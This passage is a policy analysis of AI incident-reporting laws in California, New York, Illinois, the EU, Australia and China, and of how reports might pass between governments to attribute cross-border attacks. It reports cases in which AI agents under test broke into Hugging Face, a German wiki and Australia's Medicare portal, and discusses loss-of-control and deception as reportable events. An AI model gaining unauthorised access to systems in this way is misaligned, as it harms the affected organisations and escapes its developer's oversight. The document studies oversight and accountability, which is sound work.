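Alabama then used its power to compel answers. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes sixteen requests. It demands all material on how OpenAI learned of the intrusion, a description of its safety measures, and evidence of the harm anyone suffered. If a document has been destroyed, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. The company must also return a signed affidavit with its answers and add to them if it finds more.

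One request covers every other case in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a computer, account or online service. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. It seems to cover the agents that posted on the German wiki, which the public learned about only eleven days later. A state with no AI reporting law could therefore demand more than California's law required OpenAI to report.

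Alabama could do this only because it already knew about the breach. Companies may also withhold legally privileged documents. OpenAI's technical report says that outside lawyers retained experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help them with the response. The company might therefore argue that some of the experts' work is privileged.

Another of Alabama's requests requires OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of its tests. The state could learn a lot from interviewing them. But the company would first have to compile a list of its internal critics, which might make other employees more reluctant to speak up.

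The inquiries also show why a company might prefer not to disclose an incident. Three of the sixteen requests quote or cite OpenAI's own blog post about the breach, and the state would have known less about what to demand if the company had shared fewer details.

### What can be said for the developers

A developer that gives an incomplete or mistaken early report is not necessarily hiding something. OpenAI was still investigating when METR arrived, and its understanding changed during the visits. METR had no stake in protecting OpenAI's reputation, yet its account also changed as it received more data. An AI agent had left a large amount of data out of one early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. If a government treated every correction as proof of an earlier lie, companies would learn to report as little as possible.

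Governments can allow for this by giving more weight to the basic facts in an early report than to its explanations. A developer can often read the time of an intrusion, the account involved and the model's version from its records. Establishing why an agent acted as it did may take weeks, as the correction about the agents' motive shows.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents that no American law clearly required them to reveal. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted logs and publish their findings, including unflattering ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would share its technical report with the relevant authorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. METR described the staff it dealt with as forthcoming and thought the company had set a strong precedent.

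This conduct is evidence of good faith, but OpenAI had little to gain from silence about this breach. Hugging Face had already announced it and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI could expect to be identified eventually. Anthropic's announcement on 30 July is somewhat better evidence of candour, because the public had not heard of those three intrusions. But Anthropic made it nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, when officials and journalists were already asking whether other developers had had similar incidents.

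## Who is allowed to see a report?

Outsiders can check a developer's account only if they can read it. The three state laws and the EU AI Act all shield incident reports from public access but differ in which other officials may receive a copy. These rules bind the authority that holds the report, so the developer can still publish its own account or send it to any government, unless a contract or another law prevents it.

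### California

SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, makes a critical safety incident report submitted to Cal OES "exempt from the California Public Records Act". Journalists, researchers and foreign officials therefore have no right under that act to demand a copy. The exemption also covers summaries of risk from internal use of models and reports from whistleblowers. It doesn't by itself forbid Cal OES to release any of these documents.

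The exemption applies only to reports submitted to Cal OES. It doesn't cover a 24-hour emergency disclosure that a developer makes to the police, though the police may have other grounds for withholding it.

California's constitution gives the public a right of access to official records, so the legislature had to explain why it was limiting that right. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) says that publishing the reports could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident.

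Cal OES and the attorney general may each send incident reports to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies", but neither is required to. When they do, they "shall strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. These are mostly reasons to withhold a report. Public safety could also be a reason to share one, because withholding a report about an AI agent that is still attacking hospitals is dangerous too.

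The rules are tighter for the summaries of risk from internal use. Cal OES must limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information", and the summaries are not among the documents it may forward. The limit applies to "any reports related to internal use". It probably doesn't cover incident reports, because it is in the provision on summaries and a separate provision allows Cal OES to forward incident reports. But the phrase could also describe an incident report about a model in testing, so a cautious official might hesitate to forward a report on something like the Hugging Face breach.

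### New York and Illinois

Illinois copied most of California's rules. The Illinois General Assembly named the same four kinds of recipient and the same four risks to "strongly consider", and restricted internal-use reports to people with a specific need to know. It also exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

New York gave its new office, DIGIT, more freedom to share reports. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the original RAISE Act, lets the office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries "to other governmental entities at their discretion". The suggested factors include how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues and whether agencies need to coordinate, which are mostly reasons to share. DIGIT "may consider" the four risks that California's officials must strongly consider, but it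 must consider sending reports to the attorney general.

When Governor Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* listed wider access to incident reports among the bill's advantages over California's law.

New York's reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, as IRMI notes, and they remain exempt after DIGIT forwards them. But the exemption applies only to New York's law, so a federal agency that received a copy would have to apply federal disclosure rules.

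Arnold and Llerena find it "confusing" that some states restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. These assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, such as an unexpected advance in AI research, or deceptive behaviour that did not lead to a reportable incident. The federal government usually leads on national security, and states often lack the expertise. The developer has already borne most of the cost of producing an assessment by the time a state receives it, so Arnold and Llerena see little sense in leaving it "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Their criticism also applies to California, but much less to New York.

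One argument for the restriction is that a summary may describe what an unreleased model can do, which would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. Another is that developers decide how much to put in a summary, and might write less if they expected more people to read it. But security is a poor reason for keeping the summaries from the federal government, which has more experience protecting secrets than a state emergency office does.

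### The European Union

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to "respect the confidentiality of information and data" that they obtain. The interests it protects include trade secrets, source code, national security, inspections and legal proceedings. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Digital Omnibus did not change it. The amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include none to the articles between 77 and 95.

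Article 78's confidentiality obligations cover reports on general-purpose models because the last paragraph of Article 55, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, applies them to anything authorities obtain under that article, "including trade secrets". The EU's general law on access to documents lets people in the EU request Commission records, but the Commission can refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation.

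Article 55 requires the developer to report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, but it doesn't define when that is appropriate. If the developer tells only the AI Office, the Office may pass the information on, because Article 78(4) preserves existing rights and duties on "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings". Article 55 does not require it to do so. A French cybersecurity agency investigating an attack on a hospital might therefore see a report only if the developer or the AI Office decides to share it.

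The AI Office has firmer obligations for the AI systems it supervises directly. It must forward reports of serious incidents in high-risk systems and share what outside experts find when they help it monitor a system. However, it may use information it collects under its new powers to investigate these systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". If it inspected a company's chatbot and found evidence that a foreign state was involved in an attack, this rule could stop a government from using that evidence in a diplomatic protest. The restriction does not apply to incident reports that developers file under Article 55.

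Authorities must also "delete the data collected as soon as it is no longer needed" for its original purpose. A government that asks for the logs of an attack two years later might therefore find that the AI Office has deleted its copy. A developer that signed the Code of Practice should still have its own incident documentation, because the Code requires it to keep those records for five years.

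### Sharing with countries outside the EU

Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. The EU or the member state must already have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection.

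This permission, in Article 78(5), extends to reports on general-purpose models because it covers "confidential information" of any kind. It applies directly to the Commission and does not depend on Article 55. A developer could therefore make only a weak objection that Article 55 brings in the confidentiality *obligations* in Article 78 but not this permission.

The restriction to regulatory authorities could be a bigger obstacle. Foreign governments often rely on an intelligence or cybersecurity agency to attribute cyberattacks, and that agency may not be a regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Arnold and Llerena recommend as a source of expertise for American policymakers, began as a research body without regulatory powers. An arrangement might have to name a regulator to receive the report and allow that regulator to share the contents with other parts of its government.

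No confidentiality arrangement made for the AI Act appears to be public. In July 2026 Arnold and Llerena wrote that the United States and its allies still had to pay to set up a system for sharing this information. Until an arrangement exists, Article 78(5) gives the AI Office no basis for sending a confidential report abroad. The Office might still warn another country about a particular software flaw if the warning revealed nothing confidential.

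### Could the authority give a report to a foreign government?

Suppose an agent injures patients at a hospital in Osaka, and its developer files a report under each of the four laws. The Japanese government asks each authority for a copy.

| Law | Permitted recipients | What the text allows for a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Silent; the list leaves foreign governments out, so probably no |
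| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four kinds of recipient | Silent; probably no, for the same reason |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Other governmental entities" | Does not mention foreign governments, but the wording is broad enough to permit it |
| EU, AI Act | EU authorities, and foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | Permits it with an arrangement; otherwise forbids sending confidential information |

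The California and Illinois laws list who can receive a report, and the lists would have little purpose if officials could send reports to anyone they chose. A lawyer could still argue that sending one to Japan is allowed, because neither law expressly forbids it and neither list includes the word "only". But an official at Cal OES would probably refuse, because they would have to justify the risk to trade secrets without any clear authority for taking it.

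In New York, whether DIGIT could send a report to the Japanese government depends on the phrase "governmental entities", which the law does not define. The New York State Senate text uses the narrower term "federal authorities" elsewhere, which suggests that "governmental entities" covers more than federal bodies. But the law protects forwarded reports only through an exemption from New York's records law, which cannot bind the Japanese government, and this suggests the drafters were thinking mainly of bodies in the state. On the plain wording, DIGIT could send the report, though it would be wise to get a written promise of confidentiality first. No court has considered the question, because the law takes effect only in January 2027.

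Any state that dealt directly with Japan could also face a constitutional objection, since foreign relations are mainly a federal responsibility.

Under one part of the state laws, Japan might get information directly from the developer, without going through any of these offices. In an emergency, the developer must tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and the laws do not require that authority to be American. If patients in Osaka were still in imminent danger, the Japanese police would be an obvious choice.

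### The federal route

A state report would most naturally reach another country through the federal government, which conducts foreign relations and is allowed to receive reports under all three laws. But there are several points along the way where a report might not be passed on.

California might never send a report to the federal government. Even if Cal OES wanted to send one, SB 53 does not specify which agency would receive it and refers only to "the federal government". A report of an AI attack on a foreign hospital could concern the FBI, the cybersecurity agency and the State Department, and each might assume that another was handling it.

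The state laws do not require a federal agency to do anything with a report it receives. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so the agency's lawyers might want to remove parts of the report or ask the developer for consent before sharing it. Officials could classify the report if it revealed a weakness in American systems or the abilities of a model that the military used. They might also be reluctant to tell an ally, and even more reluctant to tell a rival, that an American company's model had injured its citizens.

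Congress could also cut off state reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. If Congress pre-empted the reporting duty without replacing it, Cal OES would have no new reports to forward.

### The annual reports

The public may learn something about incidents from the states' annual reports. California's are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. Each must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that officials have reviewed. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

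The reports go to the governor and to legislators. None of the three laws expressly requires the authority to publish them, though a document sent to a whole legislature is unlikely to stay private. California's attorney general must produce a separate annual report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. The EU AI Act's Articles 55 and 78 do not require an annual report on incidents.

Reports will be hard to anonymize with so few frontier developers. If Cal OES had received a single report in 2026, almost any useful description of it would point to the company. A count of zero would identify nobody. It would show that developers had reported nothing that Cal OES counted as a critical safety incident, but not whether they had concealed anything.

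New York and Illinois must also use their annual reports to recommend any changes to the law. In California, the Department of Technology does this, and its yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". AGORA's copy of the law does not list "critical safety incident" among the definitions to review, even though the dispute over the Hugging Face breach was about that definition.

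### Is the secrecy justified?

Secrecy is easiest to defend when a report describes a security flaw that nobody has fixed. OpenAI's agents used unknown flaws in a package server to reach the internet, and publishing those flaws early could have helped other attackers. An EU report could be even more dangerous, because its root cause analysis may include the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards. But this danger shrinks once companies fix the flaws. None of the state exemptions has an end date, so they long outlast the reason California's legislature gave for them.

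The argument for keeping reports confidential to protect trade secrets depends on how much a report contains. A company would be unlikely to reveal a trade secret by filling in the four fields of a state form. The EU's nine items could reveal much more about how a model and its safeguards work.

Confidentiality might also make developers more candid. A company that expects competitors and journalists to read its report will probably have lawyers remove every unnecessary detail. Arnold and Llerena want governments to share reports more widely, but accept that companies need clear rules to protect their intellectual property. But the state laws offer developers only limited reassurance, because the attorney general, who can sue them, may also see the report. In Illinois, the developer must send it to the attorney general directly.

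If a report is confidential, outsiders cannot correct it. Independent researchers uncovered the German wiki incident, and METR corrected the public explanation of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena observed that outside experts had already proved invaluable within days of the breach becoming public, and that many of the best questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. People could challenge Cal OES's view that the breach was not reportable only because so much about it was public. If the office misjudged a confidential report, legislators would not learn of the mistake unless someone chose to send them a copy.

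Victims and other companies that run the same vulnerable software may also be left uninformed, because California and Illinois do not list them as permitted recipients of a report. Officials could perhaps issue a general warning without releasing the report. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have clear power to warn vulnerable companies.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the EU's rules on different grounds, arguing that Article 78 appears balanced but in practice favours companies over oversight. It proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms, so that they need not choose between transparency and secrecy. The post quotes Article 78 as saying that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words do not appear in Article 78, which does list the Act's effective implementation among the interests that confidentiality should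 protect. The criticism is stronger when applied to Article 78(2), which allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary". A company could use that phrase to resist a broad request for logs, even though investigators often cannot tell which logs matter until they have read them.

Illinois partly resolves the conflict between secrecy and outside checking. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year and give it the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove anything from the developer's premises, but must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, including how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could discover that staff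 had overlooked one. The audit does not expressly cover whether the developer filed the incident reports the law required.

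## Do channels exist for passing this evidence between countries?

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out in September, from an email OpenAI sent to an inbox for public tip-offs. If Services Australia, which runs the portal, had noticed the break-in itself in June, a foreign intelligence service would have been an obvious suspect, and the evidence that could have ruled one out was in OpenAI's logs.

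Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI was training the model for internal use only, without the safeguards on its public products. The company told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

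### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

Most of the dates below come from the tabled documents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, gives the dates when Services Australia contacted the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and OpenAI.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
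|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia. | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw and tell the Signals Directorate. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. | 92 |
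| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details. | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach at the United Nations in New York, where it is still 23 September. | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell Australia. The government then took nine days to tell its most senior security officials. A legal deadline could have shortened only the 29 days. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, running from 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August. Earlier notice would have been useful because others could still exploit the flaw when Services Australia tested for it in September.

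OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. It said it had waited to report the breach until it could explain it fully, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny.

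OpenAI also had no obvious person to contact. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and after reading the email it waited eleven days to ask for details, although OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A reporting duty would not have fixed this unless it also named someone to receive the report.

### What OpenAI was obliged to tell Australia

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Australia's data breach rules apply to the organisation that holds the personal information, which was Services Australia, and its critical infrastructure rules require operators to report attacks on their own systems. Neither set of rules requires the developer of an intruding AI to report the intrusion. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how criminal and privacy laws may apply to such intrusions, but laws against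 hacking do not require the hacker to notify the victim.

The American and European laws were little help either. The breach did not fit California's category for loss of control because nobody was injured, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. In the EU, it would be hard to argue that copying some non-public files from an Australian server was one of the four listed harms, and OpenAI could have invoked the exemption for research. Even if one of these laws had applied, the report would have gone to authorities in California or the EU, who would not have had to tell the Australian government.

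*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies generally decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. OpenAI informed the European Commission of the Hugging Face breach within about a day. It told Australia about a break-in to a government system 29 days after documenting it. Europe's legal duty to report may explain the difference, but OpenAI may also have needed longer to understand an old log than a recent attack.

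### What Australia proposed

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on reporting thresholds, on which agencies should share information, and on what AI companies should have to disclose. The terms also mentioned Australia's work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents.

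On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations but withheld the review's findings. The main recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. That wording has no threshold for deaths or damage, so a law based on it could cover the Medicare breach. But the recommendations do not create a duty to report or set a date for one, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

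The Australian government has promised more than the recommendations call for. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and set up an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

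Two of the recommendations may be hard to combine. One is to protect companies that report incidents and near misses, along the lines of Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use information that a company volunteers after a cyberattack. The other is to make it a criminal offence not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's own AI model. A company that fears prosecution will want its lawyers to check a report closely before sending it. Parliament could bar prosecutors from using the report itself but let them gather the same facts from other sources, in which case the report would still help them find those facts.

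### How few countries have a duty of their own

Most governments are in Australia's position. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that they call "middle powers" because they host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies use the models. On serious incident reporting, the mapping records 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences, where the researchers looked for a provision and established that there was none. One jurisdiction can have several of each, so these figures are not counts of countries.

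A government would learn less from developers than even the 27 suggest. Across all the subjects in the mapping, only 22 per cent of provisions are in binding law. The reporting duties mostly use channels from older regimes, such as those for financial firms or online platforms, and bind the businesses those regimes already covered. A bank might have to report an AI system's failure even though the company that trained the model would not.

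The middle powers' rules have the same gaps as the EU and Californian rules, such as the lack of a general duty to report near misses. California has several frontier developers, so the lack of a local one is unlikely to be the cause. Britain also has no general duty to report near misses. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's rules.

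A country without its own reporting duty may not benefit from the EU's, because a company can easily send an incident report to one government and not another. With data protection, many companies applied European rules worldwide because running two systems was expensive. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI will be different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans at little extra cost. They also cite Iradukunda (2025), who argues that signatories to the EU Code will follow its safety measures in every market because the measures apply to the model itself. That may be true of safeguards, but incident reports are documents that can be withheld without changing the model.

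China, where several leading developers are based, has different reporting rules. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must keep the records and report to the authorities. This duty has no casualty threshold, so it covers much more misuse than California's law does. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they would not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test.

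Since November 2025, rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to report them within four. Reports must include any clues to the attacker's identity and route, which is closer to what an attribution agency needs than anything on the American state forms. But the duty falls on the operator of the damaged network, so a Chinese developer whose agent attacked a hospital in another country could argue that it had no incident of its own to report. A 2021 Chinese regulation also forbids giving details of an unpublished software flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker, so a developer explaining to a foreign hospital how its agent got in might have to leave out the most important detail, the flaw the agent used.

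### What the existing channels can carry

Governments already exchange some information about AI and cyberattacks. None of the four arrangements below gives a foreign government the right to see a developer's report.

| Arrangement | What it can carry now | What it lacks for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Methods for testing models, and test results | A duty on anyone to send it incident reports |
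| OECD reporting work | Shared definitions and comparable descriptions of incidents | Confidential logs, and speed |
| Cybersecurity response teams | Warnings about flaws, malicious software and suspicious network addresses | The agent's instructions and the customer's identity |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Urgent messages between the two governments | A legal route from the developer to the American end of the line |

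Nine countries and the EU founded the network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in November 2024. Its members have the expertise to read an agent's logs, and they know one another. But China was not a founding member, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the countries they mapped lacks the power to act on what it finds. The British institute can produce its own incident evidence. It published nineteen cases, recorded during ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email reached another part of the Australian government.

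The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an incident. If the California, EU and future Australian forms all used it, officials could compare their reports without first matching up the categories. However, the framework is voluntary. The OECD also runs an incident monitor, but it draws on news stories, so a government trying to identify an intruder would find only information that the press had already reported.

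Computer security response teams share information fastest of the four. National and company teams have exchanged warnings for decades through bodies such as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, using colour codes to show how widely a recipient may share information. They also work across political divides. The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean national teams all belong to the same Asia-Pacific group. Such a team could have told Services Australia about the flaw in June if OpenAI had known of it. But these exchanges are voluntary and designed to stop attacks. Teams can block an intruder using only a network address, whoever sent it, so they have little need to ask what the user typed.

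The US–China channel is the only one of the four intended for two rivals with frontier developers. The United States announced it in September 2026, together with a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A direct line could prevent the silence that followed the Medicare breach, since each side would know whom to call. But the US government can share only the information it has, and California is allowed but not required to forward developers' reports to it. An American official who receives a call might therefore know no more about the incident than the caller.

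In a Chatham House analysis cited by Schwab and colleagues, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic about all such arrangements. They argue that private companies hold the data on what models can do and that rival governments will not make binding commitments, so serious coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only by building on existing institutions. Australia's response gives this view some support. A breach that Albanese himself called minor in its direct effects led to a plan for a regulator within eight weeks of his announcement.

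### Which incidents should other countries hear about?

If governments do agree to share reports, they will have to decide which ones. Gomez and colleagues proposed a flowchart with three outcomes. An incident can go to "escalate", meaning that countries need to coordinate their response; to "alert", meaning that they should share information or offer help; or to "discard". An official would work through these questions in order:

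1. Was AI a causal factor, and with what confidence? If not, discard.
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, discard.
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has been hurt.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assess them together.
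5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached one of the top two of five severity levels?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination? If it does, and the harm is severe enough, escalate.
7. Would permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? If so, send an alert.

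The third question comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox triggers a notification. The fourth comes from EU rules that require banks to add together computer failures with the same root cause.

The researchers ran ten incidents through the flowchart, varying some of them to see which details changed the outcome. Five reached "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the state-sponsored espionage campaign. It worked less well for harms that accumulate. xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and the case reached "escalate" only because the fourth question allowed an official to count the images together. Even then, the images scored no higher than the third level in any category of harm, so the result depended on a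 judgement that the severity scale did not really support.

Two of the discarded cases are a problem for a system meant to reduce suspicion between states: an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, and the use of AI to choose military targets. The flowchart follows the exclusions in existing laws, so it discards the military case at the second question. But a government that suspects a rival usually suspects its armed forces or intelligence services, so it would most want the rival to explain cases involving them.

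The flowchart could treat the Medicare breach in two ways, depending on what "loss of developer control" means. An agent that hacks a government website when asked to do research has arguably escaped its developer's control, in which case the third question would send the case straight to "escalate". But the researchers gave only an "alert" to their own test case of a misaligned autonomous agent, so they seem to read the phrase more narrowly. On that reading, an official would group the breach with OpenAI's other incidents, find that the harm was slight, and send an alert because the same failure could affect other countries. Australia would have heard about the breach under either reading, but only once someone who knew the facts applied the flowchart, and nobody did until mid-August.

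For cross-border cases, the most important finding by Gomez and colleagues is that most legal reporting requirements apply only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model copy itself to a foreign server, or help a customer with a weapon, but be unable to observe the damage that follows, while the victim sees the damage but not its cause. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. Cross-border attacks often meet the last condition.

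Early triggers could swamp governments with false alarms. Gomez and colleagues limit this risk by reserving immediate escalation for three kinds of event, but one of them, "loss of developer control", could cover many incidents if officials read it broadly.

### When a country suspects a rival

Suppose an AI agent disrupts the signalling on a Shanghai railway in 2027 and several passengers are hurt. Chinese investigators trace the network traffic to American data centres and suspect American intelligence. A developer in San Francisco finds that its agent caused the disruption during an internal test in which staff had asked it to plan freight deliveries. The developer reports to Cal OES a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and answers "yes" to the question about internal use.

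That report is some of the best evidence that the United States did not attack China, but it is in a confidential file in Sacramento, and Cal OES probably cannot send it to the Chinese government. If the federal government has not received a copy, it is guessing when it denies responsibility, and officials in Washington might privately wonder whether an agency had run an operation without telling them.

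If Washington obtained the report and sent it through the new channel, Beijing would have reasons to doubt it. A guilty government would also say that a company's experiment had gone wrong, and it would have had up to two weeks to prepare the documents. Frontier developers sell to the American military and can receive secret orders from American courts. A report that describes what happened in a few sentences would also be easy to invent.

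The harder it would be for a guilty American government to fake the report, the more the report should change Chinese officials' minds. Suppose they initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that American intelligence ordered the attack. They also think an innocent government would send such a report nine times in ten, and a guilty one would fake it six times in ten. After reading the report, they should still put the chance of American guilt at 40 per cent (0.6 ÷ 1.5). If a guilty government could fake the evidence only one time in twenty, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why sending more documents would not help unless they were hard to forge.

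Details that the victim can check are the hardest to forge. If the developer listed the exact commands its agent sent to the railway, with times, Chinese investigators could compare them with their own records. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the July breach this way, when each recognised traces the other had found. A match would confirm that the session in the report was the one that hit the railway. But it wouldn't show who had ordered it, because American intelligence would have the same list of commands if it had run the agent itself.

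For that, Beijing would need the agent's instructions and some reason to think they were genuine. The developer could let outside experts read the complete logs and repeat the test with the same model to see whether it attacked a railway again. METR's inquiry at OpenAI was a limited version of this, but Chinese officials would not put much trust in an American organisation working on the company's premises with its permission. Experts from a country that both sides trusted would be more convincing. As GovAI notes, even the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, so at present there would usually be no independent findings to send.

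Timing can also make a report more credible. If the developer had notified several governments before China accused anyone, a later claim that Washington had invented the story would be harder to defend. The AI Office might hold an early copy, because a developer that sells in Europe may have to report there too. The Office could pass a confidential report to China only under a confidentiality arrangement with a Chinese regulator, but it would still help if a European official could confirm the filing date.

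A developer that makes this admission also accepts responsibility for injured passengers and faces lawsuits and lost customers. Companies do not usually volunteer for that, so its account is somewhat more believable than a bare government denial. Beijing could reply that Washington might promise to cover the developer's losses.

All of this is easiest when the agent was running in an internal test. If the session belonged to a customer who had opened an account under a false name, the developer could show what the customer typed but couldn't show that the customer wasn't a spy. The report might clear the company but leave the American government still under suspicion.

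The problem is different if the suspected government is China's and the developer is Chinese. Beijing could probably get the company's records quickly, because its rules send incident reports to national authorities. But a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the country's intelligence work, and American officials would certainly cite it. They would also want to see the logs themselves, which might contain details of unpublished flaws that the company cannot legally send abroad.

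Checking the evidence is also risky for the victim. To compare records, China would have to reveal some of what its investigators had found, perhaps including which parts of its railway network it monitors badly. Each government might sensibly wait for the other to go first. The players in RAND's exercise wanted China's help at once if a rogue AI was responsible for the attack on Los Angeles, but both governments would first have to agree that a rogue AI was responsible.

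### The nuclear precedent

Governments already have an agreement to notify each other of nuclear accidents. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected fallout, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Gomez and colleagues cite it as one of the models for AI escalation rules.

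Under the convention, a government must notify other countries "forthwith" of an accident that has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect their safety. The duty covers companies under its jurisdiction as well as state plants. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident and its "assumed or established cause", and add information as it becomes available. Every member names a contact point that other countries can reach at any hour.

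Several of these features would have helped Australia. The duty starts before anyone is hurt, it runs to the country that may be affected, and the notice goes to a named office instead of a public inbox. The phrase "assumed or established" allows a government to report early, before it is certain. A similar convention for AI would oblige the United States to notify Australia, so the United States would need a law requiring OpenAI to report to the US government.

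The comparison fails mainly because other countries can detect fallout. Sweden did not need Soviet cooperation to learn that a reactor had leaked, and a government that expects its neighbours to find out has little to gain from hiding an accident. An AI agent can enter a foreign server and leave without anyone noticing, as the Medicare agent did. Governments also license nuclear plants and know where they are, whereas a frontier developer can run an unreleased model in an ordinary data centre without any federal official knowing it exists.

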